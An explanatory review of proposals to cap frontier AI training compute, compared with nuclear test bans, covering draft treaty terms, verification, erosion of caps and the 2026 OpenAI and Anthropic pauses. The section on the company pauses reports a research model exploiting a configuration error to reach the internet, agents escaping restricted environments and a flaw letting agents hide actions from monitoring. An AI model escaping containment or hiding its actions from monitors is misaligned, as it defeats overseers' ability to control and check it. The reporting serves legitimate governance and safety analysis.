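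*Article IV*, published on a website named after the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is another version of the training rules, with the same thresholds but a different procedure. The developer may go ahead if the supervising agency does not respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend this period as often as it likes, so developers cannot rely on the deadline.

Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre and check how their owners used them. One way to do this is to connect the chips with slow cables, which allow inference but not large training runs with 2025 algorithms.

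Each country could face up to 20 short-notice inspections of suspected sites a year, with access within 24 hours. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. A large data centre could also do a lot of training in 24 hours, so the system depends on finding hidden chips before anyone uses them. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. By the formula above, 1,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. One such run might do little harm, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous.

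The draft would restrict research into more capable or more efficient general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and ways of training one model across many small clusters. Without these restrictions, developers could keep improving their models while staying below the compute limits. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft would allow cyberattacks or military strikes on the hardware of a state trying to build superintelligence, even one that had never joined. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The 1963 test ban treaty allows withdrawal after three months' notice, with no comparable condition.

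Scher and colleagues name a precedent for nearly every article of their draft, including three nuclear test treaties. They cite the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 as an example of a numerical cap, which leaves less room for dispute than a verbal description. The 1963 treaty, which left out underground tests, illustrates how governments can begin with what they are able to verify. They mention the 1996 treaty only as one of several that let each state use satellites and other remote sensing to check on the others. They cite other agreements more often, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention and missile treaties. They say that precedents show such provisions are feasible, not that they would work for AI.

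They also acknowledge serious drawbacks. The agreement would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and a government could misuse the monitoring against its own citizens. They consider these drawbacks smaller than the danger of superintelligence, so anyone who thinks that danger is remote has little reason to accept the plan. They concede that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist, and suggest starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information. They think a lasting halt has to be international, because an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

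### When a limit should be relaxed

Most proposals for a cap assume it will end one day but give little detail on how. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines what should allow governments to raise or drop a compute limit. He surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None stated what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end, and their exit terms mainly covered a state that wanted to leave early.

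Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. In order of importance, a condition should reflect the real level of risk, leave governments enough freedom, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. These criteria often conflict. The end of a fixed period is easy to verify, but it does not show whether AI has become safer. Developers who expected the limit to lapse could also spend the time preparing for a surge of training. A council of experts could follow the risk more closely, but governments might disagree with its judgement and resent being bound by it.

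He recommends combining the two. The limit would hold for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which development could safely continue. A government could withdraw before the period ended if circumstances were extraordinary.

Finke suggests that members give four months' notice before withdrawing, a third of the period in the draft agreement. He imagines a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members with a longer notice period might fall behind. This assumes that they would have no advance warning of the new data centre. If chip tracking worked as Scher and colleagues intend, members would learn of it earlier and could accept a longer notice period.

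### Checking research and keeping the option open

Research is harder to monitor than large training runs because much of it needs little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that around half of the new techniques used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP, to develop. Under the draft agreement, work on that scale would need no approval and could take place outside monitored facilities. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them properly takes more chips, which makes the researchers easier to notice.

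Scher lists 28 measures that could help. Five of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. He gives priority to whistleblowers as a measure against secret projects, and they might receive money and asylum for their families. Declared laboratories could accept resident auditors and let an AI system search their code for forbidden research, without showing the code to foreign inspectors. Some measures are not ready for use, and the list includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable.

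He informally estimates that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its previous level. This estimate is speculative and assumes that people do the research. If AI systems did most of it, a secret project would need few people who might reveal it, and copies of the systems would be easier to hide than a team of scientists.

Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later decided to, and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. These include steady improvement in algorithms and the training of a model that is already dangerous. Other states could not be sure that the owner of such a model had deleted every copy, since the weights of even the largest published models take up only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Governments would then have to monitor even small groups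 of chips that could run the model.

He gives no date by which governments must act, and argues that the point of no return may pass without anyone recognising it. He therefore recommends early steps that cost relatively little and keep later restrictions possible. Knowing where the chips are is useful even to a government that does not want a ban, since slowing or steering AI also requires it. But Barnett and Scher both helped to write the draft agreement, and Finke assumes a similar cap, so these papers are not independent evidence that a cap is the best approach.

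### The company pauses of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) try to escape from its restricted research environments. Some escaped to the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these flaws and tightened its network restrictions. On 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, it resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and internal use of its frontier models.

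OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training, and announced the resumption on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

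Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed an earlier stage of training, the pre-training of its next model. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put it off by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model should behave as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay.

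| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Training of its most capable models | Pre-training of its next model |
| How long | 11 days, until 1 October 2026 | At least six weeks, from November 2026 |
| Reason given | A model gained internet access | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Condition for resuming | Repairs and tests of its defences | Enough progress by January, in Anthropic's own judgement |
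| Status in early December | Resumed | Delay continuing |

Neither halt was complete, and neither set a limit in FLOP. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to areas such as safety and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

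Both companies say that stopping set them back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check either claim, though Anthropic's transfer of staff is a more lasting commitment than a short delay.

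### What the companies want from governments

In September, Amodei called for slower frontier development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. In his November essay, Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* gives the most detailed account of his proposals. He wants companies to assess the risks before each new training run, and independent evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Regulators could ban the release of a model they found too dangerous. For an initial period of about 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve its successors, except for limited safety work.

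Amodei considered two kinds of law to slow the development of the most powerful models. One would limit the computation companies may use to increase AI capabilities. The other, which he prefers, would forbid training or deploying models above a certain level of ability unless the company had suitable safeguards. He left the exact thresholds to the regulator. Scher and colleagues avoided limits based on ability because nobody can predict a model's abilities. A regulator might partly solve this by testing models during training, but it would learn of a dangerous ability only after the model had acquired it.

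OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for a flexible ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before moving to the next level, and the ceiling would rise as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their models hard to compare. The proposal did not specify what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

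The companies' motives are in dispute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this kind of explanation, because companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, while the argument over AI is public. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and a slower race could reduce its spending on new models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown, but his company makes its money selling AI chips.

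Competition law gives the companies another reason to involve the government. If rivals agreed among themselves to slow down, the authorities might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

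## How far a training run resembles a nuclear test

A nuclear test gives designers information about a weapon, while a training run produces the model itself. A state that gives up testing can still build bombs, and a test ban does not immediately weaken its existing arsenal. A developer cannot release a model without training it, so a cap on training restricts new models much more directly than a test ban restricts new weapons.

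A secret training run is a more serious breach than a secret nuclear test because it gives the cheating state a model that needs little more work and costs almost nothing to copy. A nuclear test gives the state data, but it must still manufacture and deploy a weapon before it gains much.

A training run is partly an experiment too, since its results can surprise the developers as Bravo surprised its designers. But a yield limit directly restricts the size of the explosion, which is what people fear, while a FLOP limit restricts an input that is only loosely linked to what the model can do, and that link changes over time.

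### Detection from outside

A large explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. A training run sends out no such signal, although a big enough data centre is hard to hide. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the largest run possible by 2030, at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, would need tens of millions of H100-class chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. But the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban runs 200,000 times smaller. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are being used to train a model or to answer users' questions.

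*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes the success of nuclear verification to physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. One treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors needed a way to tell them apart. No comparable method exists for detecting harmful AI behaviour before it happens. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

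That objection is strong against limits based on what a model can do, but weaker against a compute cap, because operations can be counted. But someone has to count them inside the data centre, or trust chips that do so. The 1963 treaty worked without monitoring provisions because each government could watch the atmosphere with its own instruments. A training cap is closer to the ban on small underground tests, which the 1963 negotiators failed to agree on.

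### Permitted and forbidden work on the same machines

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between civil and military use. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, so a country can accept fuel from abroad and promise not to make either. They find no such line in AI, where a system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

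A compute cap avoids this problem by ignoring purpose, much as the negotiators of 1976 gave up trying to tell civil explosions from military ones and applied the same yield limit to both. But the same chips can switch within a day from running an existing model for customers to training a forbidden one. Barnett wants monitoring that can tell these uses apart without revealing much else. If states did not trust it, he suggests, they might have to switch off their AI chips and let rivals' inspectors confirm that they had. This would end the benefits of existing models along with the forbidden training, whereas nuclear test bans did not require states to close power stations.

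### The number of actors and what they stand to lose

In 1958 three governments tested nuclear weapons, and each could end its tests by ordering its own laboratories to stop. Most AI training, however, is done by companies. Klyman and Piliero cite a count in which companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two.

For frontier training, Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on 5 to 10 of the largest companies. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three firms, whereas each type of equipment on the main international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. These figures suggest that AI chips resemble fissile material more closely than training runs resemble nuclear tests, since both are scarce physical inputs that a government can control. The parallel is imperfect because a bomb uses up its plutonium, while a cluster of chips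 can train one model after another. The number of actors regulators would need to watch also depends on the compute cap, because few companies can afford a frontier run but far more could afford one that uses 10^24 FLOP.

The comparison is weakest on commercial value. The American programme for civil nuclear explosions ended after disappointing results, and hardly anyone outside the laboratories and armed forces lost money when testing stopped. AI companies sell what their training runs produce, so a government that imposed a cap would face opposition from them, their investors and many of their customers. It could reduce the losses by allowing people to keep using existing models, as the draft agreement does. A cap would still prevent improvements, and its supporters and opponents would estimate their value very differently.

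### Whether discovery comes in time

Detecting a nuclear test quickly is usually enough, because rivals then have time to respond. Seismologists can locate a large explosion within hours, long before the state that conducted the test can turn the results into deployed weapons. Even the surprise Soviet test series of 1961 did not decide the Cold War.

A training run has to be detected earlier than a nuclear test does. Daley points out that detection after someone has trained and copied a model "provides information, not a warning". Barnett adds that ordinary training creates many copies, because developers spread the model over many chips and save versions of it as they go. Deleting the model afterwards would therefore reassure few rivals.

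The time inspectors have to stop a prohibited training run depends on the size of the breach. At half speed, 10,000 H100 chips would take almost four months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, which gives inspectors a reasonable chance to find and stop it. The same chips would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in only about 28 hours. Inspectors could not arrive in time, so the agreement would have to rely on knowing beforehand where the chips are and on automatic checks during training.

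### Substitutes for large training runs

Limits on nuclear testing constrained weapons development least when designers had a good substitute, such as underground tests after 1963 or simulation of existing warheads since the 1990s. AI developers facing a cap on training runs could also turn to substitutes, including better algorithms and data, more computation when a model is in use, and smaller models that learn from larger ones.

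Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has found that the gains from better methods are large but poorly understood. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2, released in 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the later model would have been about a million times more efficient, but the two models' basic designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Much of the gain probably came from better training data, some of which other models had produced.

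Another part may come from methods that work better in larger runs. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, researchers compared a modern transformer, the design behind current chatbots, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds at much larger sizes, a cap would also limit how much developers gain from some of their best ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports this with a review of past advances, which found that the largest ones took a great deal of computation to develop and validate. The transformer experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the proposed cap, so extending their results to the cap is speculative.

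Developers can also use more computation each time someone uses a model. Reasoning models do this by working through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI lists an estimate that, on some science and mathematics tests, the early ones did about as well as an ordinary model with ten times the training. Daley cites such models as a reason training compute cannot remain a good measure forever. But this substitute for training also needs chips. Barnett notes that if dangerous results required a lot of computation during use, only large clusters could produce them, and a cap would already have placed those clusters under monitoring.

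The substitute that takes the least computation is distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training computation. Distillation spreads abilities that an existing model has but does little to create new ones. Under a cap, it would help many developers catch up with the best existing models but would help the leaders much less.

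At first, these substitutes might be less complete than underground testing was, because several depend on large models or large experiments. The longer-term outlook is worse for a cap, because weapons simulations still rely on data from tests that ended in the 1990s, while AI developers can keep finding better methods and checking them with permitted runs.

### How fast a fixed cap erodes

A kiloton was the same amount of energy in 1990 as in 1974, so the 150-kiloton limit did not loosen with time. A limit in FLOP does. If a cap is *C* and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a run at the cap matches a run today of

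*C* × *g*^*t*

Two estimates published in December 2025 give an idea of *g*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 sets of test questions. They assumed that

*A* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *A* is a model's ability, *F* its training computation and *b* the quality of its methods. The computation needed for a fixed ability then falls each year by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*), where Δ*b* is the yearly rise in *b*. With their average values of 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, this comes to about 6. A second measure, based on the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, gave about 9.

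The other estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote the draft agreement. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least computation any model had needed to reach each of a series of ability levels. Between 2023 and 2025, that amount fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one averages the levels. After considering other evidence, MIRI expected a factor of about 20. It also restated an older estimate of threefold a year, which covers only pre-training between 2012 and 2023.

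The table applies these rates to a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Equivalent today after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Older estimate for pre-training | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^27 |

In three years, at the sixfold rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could do in 28 hours what would take it about eight months today. Governments could lower the cap to compensate, but to hold ability constant they would have to cut it to about 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than half the size at which the draft agreement starts to require approval, and 16 H100s could finish such a run in a little over three days. Even at the threefold rate, the cap would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would then have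 to look for much smaller clusters.

All these rates are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 a year, which is wide mainly because they had only three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate *k* from. Compounded over three years, that range runs from no erosion to a factor of 125,000. MIRI's 80% interval is 2 to 200 a year. On the forum LessWrong, a critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called its method unreliable, and the rates for individual ability levels do run from about 2 to 30,000. But the dispute is mostly about how fast the erosion is. The same critic expected the computation needed to match one leading DeepSeek model to fall roughly thirteenfold in a year.

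Another reason for caution is that a cap would probably erode more slowly than the rates in the table imply. MIRI measured how quickly developers catch up with an ability that someone else has already reached, often with the help of a larger model's output. If a cap stopped anyone from moving ahead, developers would have fewer new models to learn from, and methods that need large runs would be harder to develop. Barnett still thinks governments would probably have to restrict research as well to hold AI back for more than a few months, so a cap on its own may be useful mainly for gaining time.

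### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, doubts that better monitoring technology would by itself make an agreement easier. He considers a modest arrangement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set size and let the other side monitor it. Both could go on developing AI and would gain some warning of what the other was doing. He assumes that both want this, but a country that expected a short lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

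His argument builds on Coe and Vaynman's point that inspection can reveal too much as well as too little. To check the size of a run, inspectors might ask about the number of chips, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show how fast a country can mobilise its computers and which sites do secret work. AI can extract more from such records than a human analyst can, and a rival can store them until it has better tools. The inspected state therefore restricts what it shares. This increases doubt about compliance, which opponents at home use to demand stricter checks, and those renew the fear of spying.

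An invented example shows how better monitoring could backfire. Suppose a state needs 40 units of access to feel sure its rival is complying, and the rival will tolerate up to 60. Any level between the two would work. Better analysis then reduces the access needed to 30, but it also makes each unit more revealing, so the rival will now tolerate only 25 and no agreement is possible. If tolerance had fallen only to 50, the room for agreement would have stayed the same. Daley shows that the harmful outcome is possible but has no measurements of how likely it is.

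Supporters of chip-based verification did most of their technical work before Daley's article, so they do not answer him directly, but they do offer ways to reveal less about a laboratory's work. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing. Daley would reply that a record of when chips are busy can reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments.

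Cryptography might eventually let a developer prove that a computation followed the rules without revealing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such proof took 803 seconds for a single use of a fairly small model, and that existing methods still expose the model's design. Other measures are closer to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) considers chips that would work only after an approved program had checked the model's inputs and outputs. It rates the feasibility as medium and the development time as one to four years. A physical restriction, such as the slow cables in the draft agreement, may be better still from Daley's point of view, because inspectors can check the cables with far less information about the work.

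Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. This is good evidence that fear of spying need not prevent agreement, but it applies less clearly to data centres, which hold commercial and intelligence secrets unrelated to the forbidden activity.

Daley does not conclude that verification is hopeless. He wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected state see what its rival has collected. Nobody has shown that this works against a hostile government. He also proposes joint verification tests before negotiating positions harden. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by spending two decades developing methods that the 1996 test ban later used. AI developers may change their methods completely within two decades,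 so joint tests for AI would need to produce results much faster.

### The sceptics' best case

The strongest argument against the nuclear comparison comes from the history of the test bans. Governments mostly accepted limits on tests they could replace or no longer much needed. Under a cap on training, the leading countries would have to give up the most valuable part of a technology while it is still advancing quickly.

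The test bans could also survive failures. North Korea tested six times, and the other nuclear states carried on without testing. If a single superintelligent system could be as dangerous as Scher and colleagues fear, one successful violation might defeat the purpose of a cap. The reward for cheating would also be greater, because the violator would have something nobody else had. Finally, governments limited tests after Hiroshima and the Bravo test had demonstrated the danger. They would have to limit training before any comparable demonstration, and experts disagree about whether the danger is real.

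Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should concentrate on behaviour. They suggest agreements on how states use AI, risk assessments by companies, and advance notice of large training runs, modelled on a US–Soviet agreement about dangerous manoeuvres at sea. Such measures would be easier to negotiate than a cap and would stay useful for longer as methods improve. But they concede that computing power is one aspect of AI that governments can control, and that preventing misuse of an advanced model after someone has built it will be "next to impossible". Rules on behaviour would therefore do little about what worries supporters of a cap most, the existence of such a model.

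Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that critics who list the differences miss much of the comparison's use, because it is also worth knowing which nuclear policies would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of studying the precedent, but it gives no reason to expect a cap to work. One lesson she reports even counts against an early cap. Boudreaux, whose work she reviewed, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could already destroy each other and saw a shared interest in stopping others from getting nuclear weapons. He thinks a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.
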